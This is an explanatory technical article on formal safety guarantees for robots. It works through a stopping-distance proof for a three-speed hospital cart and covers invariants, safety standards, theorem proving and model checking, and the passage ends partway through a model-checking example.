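# Formal safety guarantees for robots with bounded and unbounded action spaces

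## What does a formal safety guarantee promise, and when is an action space bounded?

A formal safety guarantee for a robot is a mathematical proof that the robot never enters a dangerous state as long as stated assumptions hold. Such proofs were developed in computer science because a program can pass every test and still contain a fault that none of the tests triggered. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Automatic proofs about systems that move in discrete steps date from the early 1980s, and researchers extended them to continuous motion in the 1990s, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard recount in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021). Azaiez and colleagues found 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply formal methods to robots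 that travel by land, water or air, but only 31 of them apply the methods to a machine-learning component.

How much a proof can guarantee depends on what the robot can do. There is much less to check for a cart that can only stop or drive at one of three speeds than for an arm that can reach anywhere on a kitchen counter and push, tip or drop what it finds there.

### States, actions and the physics

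A state describes everything that matters for safety about the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) uses the robot's position, heading, forward speed and turning speed, and the obstacle's position and velocity.

A robot's controller is the program that reads the state and picks an action, which is the command it issues at one decision. The action space is the set of commands the controller may issue at each decision. This set normally includes doing nothing, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A model of the physics then gives the states that can follow. In the model of Mitsch and colleagues, the controller sets an acceleration *a* between −*b* (full braking) and *A* (full throttle).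 Speed changes at the rate *a*, the robot moves along its heading at its current speed, and at most ε seconds pass before the controller decides again. Without that time limit the proof would fail, because the controller might never make another decision.

If a robot's possible states can be listed, its physics can be written as a table. An entry (*s*, *a*, *s*′) means that action *a*, taken in state *s*, can lead to state *s*′. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this table as the classical starting point of the field. The robot's behaviour is then a sequence of states that the table permits.

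Models of both sorts can deliberately leave some behavior unspecified. In the wheeled-robot model, the obstacle may move in any continuous way up to a top speed *V*, and the proof has to hold for every such motion. The controller may brake at any time, stay put if it has already stopped, or speed up along a new curve if a safety test allows. The model doesn't specify which option it takes, so the proof covers any driving program that keeps to these choices.

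### If the assumptions hold, the bad state never comes

Every guarantee has the same logical form, which Mitsch and colleagues write as *F* → [α]*G*. *F* is a condition on the starting state, α is the controller and the physics running together, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". If *F* is true at the start, *G* is true wherever the robot ends up.

If *G* is "the robot should not collide", it is unclear whether a slow bump counts, and even a parked robot violates *G* when somebody drives into it. A common choice is passive safety, which means the robot is never moving when a collision happens. If *s* is the robot's speed, and *p* and *o* are the positions of the robot and the obstacle, then *G* is *s* ≠ 0 → ‖*p* − *o*‖ > 0. While the robot moves, its distance to the obstacle is greater than zero.

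An assumption is anything about the robot, its surroundings or its starting state that the proof takes for granted. Some assumptions sit in *F* and others in the model itself, where they are easy to overlook. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, spell theirs out. Their planner steers wheeled robots with non-circular bodies through tight spaces, and a separate checker accepts or rejects each planned motion. Acceptance implies that the robot hits nothing, can brake safely on the way and comes to rest inside its goal, for every permitted starting state and every disturbance within the stated bounds. The implication rests on six assumptions:

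- The modelled body, motions and starting states enclose the real ones.
- Steering error, delay and braking stay within their stated bounds.
- The map marks at least all the space that is really occupied, for as long as the plan runs.
- Errors that the calculation treats as shared between robot and obstacle do have a common source.
- The checker's own arithmetic errs only on the safe side.
- Each motion and each braking manoeuvre finishes in a limited time, before the map expires.

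A programmer can settle the fifth at a desk, but most of the others are claims about hardware and surroundings that someone has to establish by measurement. For this reason, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, says that formal methods give strong guarantees only where the written criteria, the state estimates and the assumed physics fit the task.

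The order of the words in the promise also matters, because it requires a single fixed plan to work for all permitted disturbances. A planner that chose a new plan after seeing each disturbance would face a much easier problem, but its guarantee would be less useful to a robot that has to start moving before it sees the disturbance.

A failed proof, however, establishes very little. Zheng and colleagues' planner certified 202 of 270 tasks in which a robot had to stop within 5 cm of a target. The other 68 are unresolved, and some may have safe solutions that the planner did not find in time. Similarly, Krasowski and colleagues define a safety check as one that may reject safe actions but never passes an unsafe one.

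### What testing covers

A test runs a particular program with particular settings, say a top speed of 2 m/s, in the rooms that the testers thought of. A proof can keep the top speed as a symbol *V* and cover every speed from 0 to *V*, for every value of *V*. Simulation lets engineers run far more tests, but still only a finite number. Some researchers deliberately search for a failing case, which is called falsification. This finds faults well, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the robot is safe.

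Tests have the advantage over proofs of involving the real robot. Proof and simulation both work on a model, and neither can show that the model is realistic. If a wet floor halves the braking power, the theorem remains true, but the robot slides into the wall. A ten-minute trial on that floor would expose the wrong value of *b*. Mitsch and colleagues therefore treat testing, simulation and proof as complements.

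### Three kinds of action space

The simplest action space is a finite set of actions, such as stop, slow, medium and fast. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) control a simulated four-legged robot with 17-bit commands, which gives 2^17, or 131,072, possible commands. Eight bits encode the current and next patterns of feet on the ground, two the gait, four the speed (16 levels), and one each turning, crouching and jumping. Because both the set of commands and the paper's coded description of the terrain and weather are finite, the problem of building a component that corrects unsafe commands is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always ends with an answer. The procedure takes an astronomically long time in the worst case, but it remains practical with fields this small.

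A range-bounded action space is continuous and has fixed limits. The wheeled robot in *From Words to Safety* (2025) accepts any turning rate up to 1 radian per second in either direction and any acceleration or braking up to 3 m/s². Infinitely many commands lie within those limits.

Other robots have an effectively unbounded action space. Every motor in a robot arm has a maximum speed and force, so the range of commands is limited, but the combinations of movements and their effects on objects have no usable bound. The same ten-centimetre push can slide an empty cup, spill a full one or knock a third off the edge of the table. A list of the arm's actions that is useful for safety would therefore also have to cover the objects it might move.

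One robot can fall under more than one heading, depending on which part of it is considered. The four-legged robot of Rodríguez and Sánchez has a finite list of commands, but no list can capture all the ways its legs meet the ground. For this reason, they limited their proof to the commands and decided against deriving the complete walking controller from their specification. Terrain, contact forces and perception errors do not fit into a small finite model, and a controller built on such a model would be too cautious, too simplified or too large to compute.

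### Counting the choices

A cart that picks one of three speeds once a second for ten seconds has 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences of choices. A program that checks a million sequences a second can check them all in about 0.06 seconds.

A robot arm can also be controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A typical command has seven dimensions: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening and closing it, as in *PD-VLA* (2025). *OpenVLA* (2024) divides each dimension into 256 levels, which gives 256^7 = 2^56, or about 7 × 10^16, possible commands in a single step. The same checking program would need about 2,300 years for that one step. Many models also plan several steps together. In *LLaDA-VLA* (2025), the network outputs seven values for each of *K* steps. With 256 levels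 per dimension, ten steps have 2^560 possible combinations, a number with 169 digits.

A set of 2^56 commands is technically still finite, but dividing the range into levels has not made these arms easier to verify. The levels exist because language models work with a fixed vocabulary, and *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the underlying movements as inherently continuous. More recent models generate continuous commands directly, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026).

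### Why the count does not settle the matter

A proof can cover infinitely many actions at once if they share a simple structure. A cart that may drive at any speed from 0 to 2 m/s has more options than the arm with its 2^56 commands, and it is far easier to deal with. Driving slower never lengthens the distance the cart needs to stop, so an argument that works for the top speed works for all the others. (The argument itself, with its stopping distances, belongs to the next section.)

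To prove that a controller is safe when it may do either α or β, it is enough to prove separately that α is safe and that β is safe. Mitsch and colleagues write this rule as [α ∪ β]φ ↔ [α]φ ∧ [β]φ. A controller with four commands therefore needs four small proofs about one decision, and the proofs don't have to cover every sequence of commands separately.

Safety can be hard to verify even when the list of possible actions is short. Althoff and colleagues point to systems that move at a constant velocity and change it only on crossing certain boundaries. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system ever reaches a given state, though restricting the question to a limited time sometimes makes it answerable. Having only a few speeds therefore helps a great deal, but only when the rest of the model is also simple. A robot arm's model tends to lose that simplicity on contact. Moving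 more gently does not make every touch harmless, and the calculations run into further obstacles, which a later section covers.

### Invariants, reachable sets and safe fallbacks

A robot that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, and it may run for years. Proofs cover all of these decisions with an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. For example, a careful person on a ladder always keeps at least three limbs on the rungs. The climber starts with both hands and both feet in place, and lifts a limb only when the other three are holding. Three holds are enough to prevent a fall, so the climber does not fall, however long the ladder is.

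The proofs of Mitsch and colleagues have these parts. They show that the starting conditions imply an invariant *J*, that one round of the controller and the physics preserves *J*, and that *J* implies safety. Finding *J* is often the difficult part, because it usually has to be stricter than the safety rule. A car driving at 50 km/h towards a wall one metre away has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so *J* has to exclude that state.

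The reachable set is the set of all states a system could be in at a given time, from any permitted start and under any permitted disturbance. If a parent in a park loses sight of a toddler for ten seconds, and the toddler runs at 2 m/s at most, the toddler must be inside a circle with a 20-metre radius. The true set of possible positions is smaller, because benches and a pond are in the way, but the circle contains all of it. If the nearest road is 30 metres away, the toddler can't be on it. If the road is 15 metres away, the circle overlaps it, and the parent can't rule out that the toddler is there. Engineers usually compute a larger set like this circle because the exact set is rarely computable. This can cause false alarms, when the larger set includes a danger that the system can't actually reach.

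A safe fallback is an action, usually braking to a stop, that is always available and keeps the robot safe. Similarly, a pedestrian crossing a wide road in two stages steps out only if they can reach the traffic island, where they can wait as long as they need to. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) formally defines a fallback as one that must bring the robot to a resting set within a fixed time, without passing through danger, and then be able to keep it there. In the controller of Mitsch and colleagues, braking is the only command that is always allowed while the robot is moving. If the robot finds no new safe curve, it brakes along the old one, which the controller showed to be safe at the previous decision.

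Krasowski and colleagues describe a check that combines the three ideas. An action passes if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one action that also passes. The reachable set contains the states the action could lead to, and a safe fallback is the usual way to ensure that a next action exists. The availability of a verified action is then an invariant, so a robot that starts with one will always have one.

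Braking does not suit every machine. A drone cannot halt its motors in mid-air, so *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses zero altitude and zero speed as a resting state, which the drone must reach by landing. Stopping can also be wrong for ground robots. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which presents an architecture for supervising robots in dangerous workplaces, warns that a robot may stop in a hazardous spot. Passive safety permits this, and it also permits stopping where an oncoming vehicle has no room to brake. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger property, which requires the robot to leave moving obstacles enough space to avoid it.

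## How do a few permitted speeds make it provable that a robot stops in time?

Braking protects people only if the robot starts early enough, so the proof must establish how early that is. For example, a delivery cart in a hospital corridor can stand still or drive in one of three speed tiers, each a fixed speed limit: slow (0.3 m/s), medium (1.0 m/s) and fast (2.0 m/s). It must stop before it touches anyone walking in the corridor. Proving that it always will takes little more than school algebra. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) gives the argument for wheeled robots that drive along curves. The 2017 study by Mitsch and colleagues extends it to robots with a limited field of view and to any number of obstacles.

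### The distance the cart needs

Suppose the cart drives at speed *v* while a person walks straight at it at their top speed *V*. The cart's brakes slow it by *b* metres per second every second, and its controller makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The worst case begins just after a decision, because the cart then carries on for up to ε seconds before it can react. From that moment until the cart is at rest, the gap between them shrinks for three reasons:

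- **Braking distance, *v*²/2*b*.** The cart takes *v*/*b* seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, and the product of the two is *v*²/2*b*.
- **Reaction distance, *v*ε.** The cart covers this ground at full speed before its brakes come on.
- **The person's approach, *V*(ε + *v*/*b*).** The person keeps walking during both the reaction time and the braking time.

The cart therefore needs a gap of

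*D*(*v*) = *v*²/2*b* + *v*ε + *V*(ε + *v*/*b*).

With fairly gentle brakes (*b* = 1 m/s²), five decisions a second (ε = 0.2 s) and a brisk walker (*V* = 1.6 m/s), the distances in metres are:

| Tier | Braking | Reaction | Person's approach | *D*(*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 0.3 m/s | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Medium, 1.0 m/s | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.92 | 2.62 |
| Fast, 2.0 m/s | 2.00 | 0.40 | 3.52 | 5.92 |

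The person's own walking accounts for most of the distance in every tier, and for almost nine-tenths of it in the slow one. However slowly it moves, the cart needs at least *V*ε = 0.32 m, so adding a tier below 0.3 m/s would not let it move when someone is closer than that. Better brakes would shorten the distance more than a faster computer. With *b* = 2 m/s² the fast tier would need 3.32 m, whereas making ten decisions a second instead of five would save 0.36 m.

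### The rule for choosing a tier

The cart may use a tier only if the measured distance to the nearest person, minus the largest possible sensor error, is greater than *D*(*v*). Otherwise it brakes. If the distance were exactly *D*(*v*), the cart could come to rest at the moment of contact, so Mitsch and colleagues use a strict inequality. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 10 cm, the cart needs a reading above 6.02 m to drive fast.

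Other kinds of error enter the formula in the same way. If the speedometer is imprecise, the calculation uses the highest speed consistent with the reading. If the floor may be slippery, it uses the weakest braking possible on that floor. Mitsch and colleagues assume the worst combination, in which the wheels grip perfectly when the robot speeds up and slip when it brakes. If only half the cart's braking power were guaranteed, the medium tier would need 4.72 m instead of 2.62 m.

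The cart applies a higher tier's test before speeding up to that tier. When changing to a lower tier, it must brake to the lower speed before applying that tier's test. A cart still moving at 2.0 m/s with a person 2.7 m away would pass the medium test, but that test assumes a speed of at most 1.0 m/s. From 2.0 m/s, the cart needs 5.2 m to stop in front of someone who keeps walking, even if it brakes at once.

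Suppose the cart is driving fast and has just passed the fast test with a gap of 6.00 m to a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. At the next decision, 0.2 seconds later, the gap is 5.28 m, which is too little for the fast tier, so the cart brakes. It takes one second to slow to 1.0 m/s, and by then the gap is 2.18 m, which is too little for the medium tier, so the cart keeps braking. At 0.3 m/s the gap is about 0.61 m, which is too little for the slow tier as well, and the cart comes to rest with the person 8 cm away. If the person had stopped walking when the braking began, the gap at 1.0 m/s would have been 3.78 m, and the cart could have carried on in the medium tier.

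### Why the cart is always at rest before contact

One example proves nothing about other corridors and other walkers. The general proof works by induction and needs an invariant.

Let *s* be the cart's actual speed and *d* the actual gap. If the cart brakes immediately, it needs a gap of

*B*(*s*) = *s*²/2*b* + *Vs*/*b*,

which is the braking distance plus the distance the person walks in the meantime. The distance *D*(*v*) is this amount plus an allowance for the reaction time: *D*(*v*) = *B*(*v*) + ε(*v* + *V*). The invariant is that the cart is either at rest or has *d* > *B*(*s*).

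The cart starts at rest, so the invariant is true at the start. Now suppose it is true at some decision. The controller has three options.

*The cart is at rest and stays there.* The invariant remains true, whatever anybody else does.

*The cart brakes.* After *t* seconds of braking its speed is *s* − *bt*. It has covered *st* − *bt*²/2, and the person has covered at most *Vt*. Multiplying out the new requirement gives

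*B*(*s* − *bt*) = *B*(*s*) − (*st* − *bt*²/2) − *Vt*.

The real gap was big enough before, and the gap the cart needs has shrunk by the most the real gap could have shrunk, so the real gap is still big enough.

*The cart drives in tier* v. It has passed the test, so *d* > *B*(*v*) + ε(*v* + *V*). Before the next decision the gap can shrink by at most ε(*v* + *V*), so it stays greater than *B*(*v*). The cart's speed *s* never exceeds *v*, and a slower cart needs less room to stop, so *d* > *B*(*s*).

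The invariant therefore holds after every decision, and also at every instant between decisions, because the calculation works for any *t*. While the cart moves, both *B*(*s*) and the gap are greater than zero. The next section describes how Mitsch and colleagues used a computer to check a proof built on the same invariant.

The proof holds whatever path the cart takes. A cart that drives one metre along a curve ends up at most one metre from where it started, so driving straight at the person is the worst case. The person can change direction any number of times, because the proof depends only on how far they can get. If several people share the same top speed, the cart only has to check the nearest one, since the others have more ground to cover. If a corridor also has faster traffic, the cart has to check each moving object using that object's own top speed.

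The straight-line assumption can be very cautious. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle two metres in circumference. In one second it goes round twice and never gets more than about 0.64 m from its starting point, yet the basic test allows for four metres of travel in that second. They also prove a less cautious test, which measures how far the obstacle is from the circle.

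### What makes the proof so short

The proof relies on three features of the problem. First, a slower speed is always at least as safe as a faster one, because every part of *D*(*v*) that involves *v* grows with *v*. A gap that is big enough for the fast tier is therefore big enough for the others. Second, the controller can always brake, because it needs no test before doing so. Third, the danger depends on one distance, so the proof can ignore the colour of the floor, the layout of the ward and what the cart is carrying, except where they affect the braking power.

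The proof would work the same way with thirty tiers. Having only three simplifies the engineering, because engineers can calculate the three distances in advance and check them by hand.

They also put a ceiling on the speed between decisions. The general formula of Mitsch and colleagues covers a robot that may accelerate at up to *A* until its next decision:

*s*²/2*b* + *Vs*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε(*s* + *V*)).

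With *A* = 0 this becomes *D*(*s*). With *A* = 1 m/s², a cart doing 1.0 m/s could reach 1.2 m/s before its next decision, and it would need 3.18 m instead of 2.62 m. Having only three tiers can make the cart drive more slowly than safety requires. With a gap of 5 m, it could safely drive at about 1.75 m/s, but the highest tier that passes the test is 1.0 m/s.

### The reaction time that the dynamic window method left out

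Robots used a version of this test long before anybody proved it correct. In 1997 Dieter Fox, Wolfram Burgard and Sebastian Thrun published the dynamic window approach, a method for steering around obstacles. It considers pairs of a forward speed and a turning speed, each of which sends the robot along a circular arc. The method discards every pair that would not let the robot stop before the nearest obstacle on its arc, and every pair outside the "window" of speeds that the motors can reach within a short time. It then picks the remaining pair that makes the best progress towards the goal. If no pair remains, the robot stays on its previous arc.

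The 1997 test for forward speed is *v* ≤ √(2 · dist · *b*), where dist is the free distance along the arc. This means the free distance must be at least *v*²/(2*b*), which is the braking distance alone. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, the test leaves out the robot's reaction time. It also treats obstacles as stationary and assumes that the robot's speed jumps instantly to each new value.

The 1997 test allows the hospital cart to travel at 2.0 m/s with a wall two metres ahead. If the cart needs 0.2 seconds to react, it has only 1.6 m left when it starts braking, and it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

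Mitsch and colleagues use the inequality *d* > *s*²/2*b* as the invariant in their proof for stationary obstacles. The error is using it as the test for a new decision, because the robot must still satisfy the inequality at the next decision. In the three-tier example, the correct test differs from the invariant by the allowance ε(*v* + *V*).

### Four meanings of "safe"

The proof shows that the cart is at rest whenever it touches somebody. Whether that is good enough depends on what other people and vehicles can do. Mitsch and colleagues compare four definitions of safety, two of which Kristijan Maček and colleagues introduced in 2009.

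Static safety means that the robot never touches an obstacle at all. The proof has to assume that obstacles never move, which is reasonable for walls and shelves. With *V* = 0, the hospital cart would need 0.11 m, 0.70 m and 2.40 m in its three tiers. Mitsch and colleagues calculate speeds for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds. With 1.25 m of clearance, it may drive at 1.48 m/s past fixed obstacles but only 0.77 m/s past obstacles that might move at 1 m/s. With 0.25 m of clearance, as in a doorway, the two speeds are 0.61 m/s and little more than 0.12 m/s.

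The property proved above is passive safety. It lets others move as they like as long as they stay below *V*. (A later section covers faster movers.) If everything that moves is passively safe, there are no collisions, because a collision needs at least one moving party. In effect, whoever was still moving is to blame for a collision. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer object in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness* that, by this definition, a robot that moves quickly to a halt right in front of a train is not to blame. A passively safe robot also tries to stop when something approaches from behind, which makes it harder for the other party to avoid a crash.

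Passive friendly safety is stronger because it also requires the robot to leave others, such as the train, room to stop. Another vehicle that has top speed *V*, brakes at a rate of at least *b*ₒ and reacts within τ seconds needs up to *V*²/(2*b*ₒ) + τ*V* to stop, and the robot adds this distance to its own requirement. Suppose a second cart in the corridor has a top speed of 1.6 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within half a second. It needs 2.08 m to stop, so the first cart now needs 2.99 m, 4.70 m and 8.00 m in its three tiers.

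This definition requires more of other people and vehicles than passive safety does. They must have working brakes, notice the robot in time and choose to stop. The proof has two parts, one showing that the robot always leaves an obstacle enough room to stop and the other showing that the obstacle has at least one way to stop within that room. The starting conditions are also stricter. A parked robot is passively safe wherever it stands, but it does not meet this definition if it starts just around a blind corner from an approaching vehicle that has too little room to stop.

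Passive orientation safety is for robots that cannot see all around them. The robot is responsible for the obstacles that it could see when it chose its current path. It must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see, since there may be an obstacle just outside. Anything outside that area must keep out of the robot's way. This suits traffic in lanes, where drivers watch the road ahead and rely on those behind to do the same.

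It works less well in open spaces. Two robots that drive side by side and see only a narrow strip in front of them can collide when their paths cross. Lane markings visible to both would prevent this. Mitsch and colleagues show that even robots with a wider view may collide if both can make fast, sudden turns, and that a simple rule of this sort may blame neither. They add that the moment of impact may not be enough to determine who caused the collision. When one car runs into the back of another, the driver behind may have fallen asleep, or the car in front may have cut in a second earlier. A definition that assigns blame fairly therefore needs a record of what happened before the impact.

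### Laser scanners and protective zones

Warehouses and factories use much the same rule in hardware. Many mobile robots carry a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam horizontally a little above the floor and measures the distance to whatever it hits. Engineers program the scanner with several protective zones on the floor around the robot. If anything appears inside the active zone, the scanner triggers a stop. The robot switches to a longer zone before it speeds up and returns to a shorter one after it slows down. Many robots also have a warning zone further out, which makes them slow down early so that they don't have to stop for every passer-by.

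A protective zone replaces the calculation of *D*(*v*) with a check of whether a patch of floor is empty. For the hospital cart, the three zones would reach 0.91 m, 2.62 m and 5.92 m beyond its bumper, plus an allowance for the scanner's measuring error. The scanner doesn't need to recognise people or predict where they are going. But it detects objects only in one flat plane, so it misses a table top or a raised forklift tine above the beam.

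The main international standard for such machines is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, including those sold as automated guided vehicles or autonomous mobile robots. The current second edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), dates from June 2023. A revision is under way, and the German standards body's entry for the draft, DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026), is dated June 2026 and lists 9 September as the deadline for public comments.

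Several of the standard's requirements secure something that the stopping proof takes for granted. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, lists the main ones:

- The brakes must work when the power supply is interrupted, and must come on automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering. This keeps stopping available.
- The brakes must be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. The manufacturer specifies the conditions, such as speed, floor, slope and load.
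- The truck must start to stop if it exceeds its rated speed. In the proof, this is the assumption that the cart never drives faster than its tier allows.
- The truck must stay stable and keep its load in place, even during an emergency stop. A proof about distance alone would not reveal that hard braking can throw a pallet off the forks.

The detection-range requirement corresponds to the braking and reaction distances in *D*(*v*). A person walking towards the truck also uses up part of that range, so a zone that covers only the truck's own stopping distance provides static safety but not passive safety. For the hospital cart in the fast tier, the difference is 3.52 m.

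According to Pilz, a maker of industrial safety equipment, the updated standard has more detailed requirements for the active detection field. It also sets conditions under which trucks may drive faster in "restricted zones", where operators must analyse the hazards and take extra measures.

The American counterpart is ANSI/A3 R15.08, which divides the duties among three parties. Part 1, from 2020, applies to the robot's manufacturer, and ANSI describes the 2026 edition as a reaffirmation without technical changes. Part 2, from 2023, covers robots adapted to a particular site and fleets of such robots. Part 3, new in 2026, sets out the duties of the companies that use the robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported in September that Part 3 completed the series.

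These standards aim for acceptable risk, a weaker goal than a proof that covers every case. Part 1 is meant mainly for structured and semi-structured workplaces where the people who deal with the robots have had training, which excludes most visitors to a hospital corridor. ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) explains that under Part 3, users have to manage changes to both the robot's application and its surroundings. A newly polished floor or a heavier load can lower *b*, and the three distances calculated when the cart arrived would then be too short.

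## Which verification methods produce these proofs?

The stopping proof for the hospital cart is short enough to check by hand. A robot that steers along curves, misjudges its own position and runs thousands of lines of code needs a much longer proof, in which a person could easily overlook a mistake. Engineers therefore let computers do most of the checking, using five main methods. Azaiez and colleagues reviewed 181 papers and found that 130 used model checking, which searches through a table of states. Only 18 used theorem proving, although that method needs no table and can cover infinitely many speeds at once.

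### Theorem proving for software and physics together

A theorem prover is a program that builds or checks a mathematical proof one logical rule at a time. Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a prover for hybrid systems, in which software makes decisions at separate moments and physical motion continues in between. The user gives KeYmaera X a model of the controller and the physics, a starting condition *F* and a safety property *G*. The user often has to supply the invariant *J* too, because the tool can't always find one.

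Let α be one round of deciding and moving, and let α* be any number of such rounds. The tool splits the claim *F* → [α*]*G* into the three obligations of any proof that uses an invariant *J*: *F* → *J* (the invariant is true at the start), *J* → [α]*J* (one round keeps it true) and *J* → *G* (the invariant implies safety).

Most of the work goes into the middle obligation, which still contains a program and a model of the robot's motion. The tool replaces each piece of the program with its effect. For example, the claim that *x* equals 2 after the instruction *x* := 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 1 = 2. A choice between braking and driving becomes two separate claims. For motion, the tool uses either the solution of the equations of motion or a fact that stays true throughout the motion.

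Suppose the cart is braking towards a wall at distance *d*. Once the program and the motion are gone, this is left to prove:

for all *d*, *s*, *b* and *t*, if *b* > 0, 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *s*/*b* and *d* > *s*²/2*b*, then *d* − (*st* − *bt*²/2) > (*s* − *bt*)²/2*b*.

This is the braking step of the cart's stopping proof, with a wall in place of the person. KeYmaera X passes such formulas to a procedure called quantifier elimination, which can decide any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. The procedure always finishes, but the time it needs can grow enormously with the number of variables.

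This method doesn't need a list of speeds because its proof holds for all *s*. The top speed of obstacles, the braking power and the reaction time are also symbols, so engineers who fit better brakes can substitute the new braking power without redoing the proof. In one version of the model, the robot may choose any acceleration from full braking to full throttle, which is a range-bounded action space. The proof for this version is only slightly longer.

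Curved motion is harder to verify because formulas with sines and cosines can be undecidable. Mitsch and colleagues instead describe the robot's heading with two ordinary variables and an equation for how they change as it turns. They prove that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position, without working out where on the curve it is. The square simplifies the arithmetic but makes the robot more cautious, because the rule compares the required distance with the larger of the east–west and north–south gaps. A person standing diagonally from the robot therefore has to be up to √2 times as far away. In its fast tier, the hospital cart would need up to 8.37 m in that direction instead of 5.92 m.

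The proof of passive safety needed 12 lines of human guidance, which the tool expanded into 51,956 steps. Running the proof took 268 seconds on an ordinary processor, including 229 seconds of arithmetic. The proof for robots with a limited field of view took about 17 minutes. Every step has to pass through a small core program, so a mistake elsewhere in the tool can't produce a false theorem.

Because a robot that never moves satisfies every safety property in this section, Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their safe robot can reach a goal. In one theorem, at least one run of the controller takes the robot into a goal region on a straight lane, and no run overshoots it. The region has to be wider than the reaction distance plus the braking distance at the approach speed. For the hospital cart in its slow tier, that sum is 10.5 cm. The theorem shows that the controller can reach the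 goal if it makes the right choices, but a badly written program could still never get there.

Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS* that no algorithm can settle every claim of this kind, so developers have to combine automatic proof with their own ideas. In their example, an outside disturbance adds at most *d*max to the acceleration of a car on a straight road, so its braking distance can reach *v*²/(2(*B* − *d*max)), where *B* is the braking power. On a 2% downhill slope, which adds about 0.2 m/s², the hospital cart would need 2.5 m instead of 2.0 m to brake from 2.0 m/s. The prover checks only a model of the controller, so the separate program that runs on the robot may still contain errors.

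### Proof about the program code

Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012), in *Guaranteeing Functional Safety*, worked on the program itself, a collision-avoidance component they wrote in C for driverless factory vehicles. The component takes the measured speed and turning rate, each as a range wide enough to include the measuring error, and computes the area of floor the vehicle could sweep before it stops. If a laser scanner detects anything inside that area, the vehicle has to stop. The component recalculates the area continuously, so this method doesn't need a list of speed tiers either.

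The developers wrote a contract for each C function that states what must be true when the function starts, what will be true when it ends and which parts of memory it may change. The contract for the central calculation requires, in effect, that the computed area contain every point the vehicle touches while it drives on for its reaction time and then brakes. The developers used Isabelle, a general-purpose theorem prover, to show that the code fulfils its contracts. Isabelle checks each step and fills in the simple ones, but a person has to plan the proof.

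Täubig and colleagues proved 29 of their 39 functions in this way. Because time was running out, they agreed with the certifying body to leave some functions out. These included the main function, which calls all the others, and the function that converts the area into a distance for each laser beam. They tested these two instead. The formula for braking distance was proved on paper, and Isabelle confirms only that the code computes it correctly. The Isabelle proofs also treat the computer's numbers as exact, so the developers tested for rounding errors and for numbers too large to store.

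The certifying body, TÜV Süd Rail, accepted the component for uses up to SIL 3. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which measure how reliably a safety function has to work. Collision avoidance for driverless factory vehicles usually requires SIL 2, while railway signals typically require SIL 4. For a function in constant use, SIL 3 allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years. Nobody can run a program long enough to confirm such a rate, so for software the standard prescribes how to develop and check it. The certificate confirms that the developers followed the SIL 3 process and that the reviewers found no safety objection. It doesn't cover building an actual vehicle.

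The whole effort took about 30 person-months, not counting the development of the proof tools. Täubig and colleagues asked experienced project managers how much effort conventional development and certification would have taken. The two who answered estimated 12 and 87 person-months, which mainly shows how uncertain such estimates are.

The component can compute a larger area than necessary. When the developers gave it a single braking measurement, it overestimated the area for straight driving by up to 39%. The maximum overestimate fell to 12% with two measurements and 1% with nine. An oversized area is safe but makes the vehicle stop more often, and the proof does not limit how often.

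### Model checking and the controller as a player in a game

Model checking starts from a table of states and permitted steps. The tool follows every possible sequence of steps until it finds no new states, then either confirms that the property always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a bad state. Controller synthesis starts from a similar table but without a controller. It treats the robot and its surroundings as opponents in a game and works out which commands keep the robot safe whatever the surroundings do.

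A simplified version of the hospital cart is small enough to work through by hand. The cart can stand still or drive in its slow, medium or fast tier. The distance to the nearest person falls into one of four zones, from zone 1 (closest) to zone 4 (everything far away). The four speeds and four zones give 16 states. In each round, the cart keeps its speed or moves up or down by one tier, and the new speed applies at once. Then the distance stays in its zone, grows by one zone or shrinks by one. If it shrinks from zone 1, the person and the cart touch, and the cart loses if it is moving at that moment.

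Suppose a programmer writes this rule: aim for fast in zones 3 and 4, for medium in zone 2 and for a stop in zone 1. A model checker would find the following counterexample, starting in zone 4 with the cart driving fast:

1. The cart stays fast, and the gap shrinks to zone 3.
2. The cart stays fast, and the gap shrinks to zone 2.
3. The cart slows to medium, and the gap shrinks to zone 1.
4. The cart slows to slow, and it hits the person.

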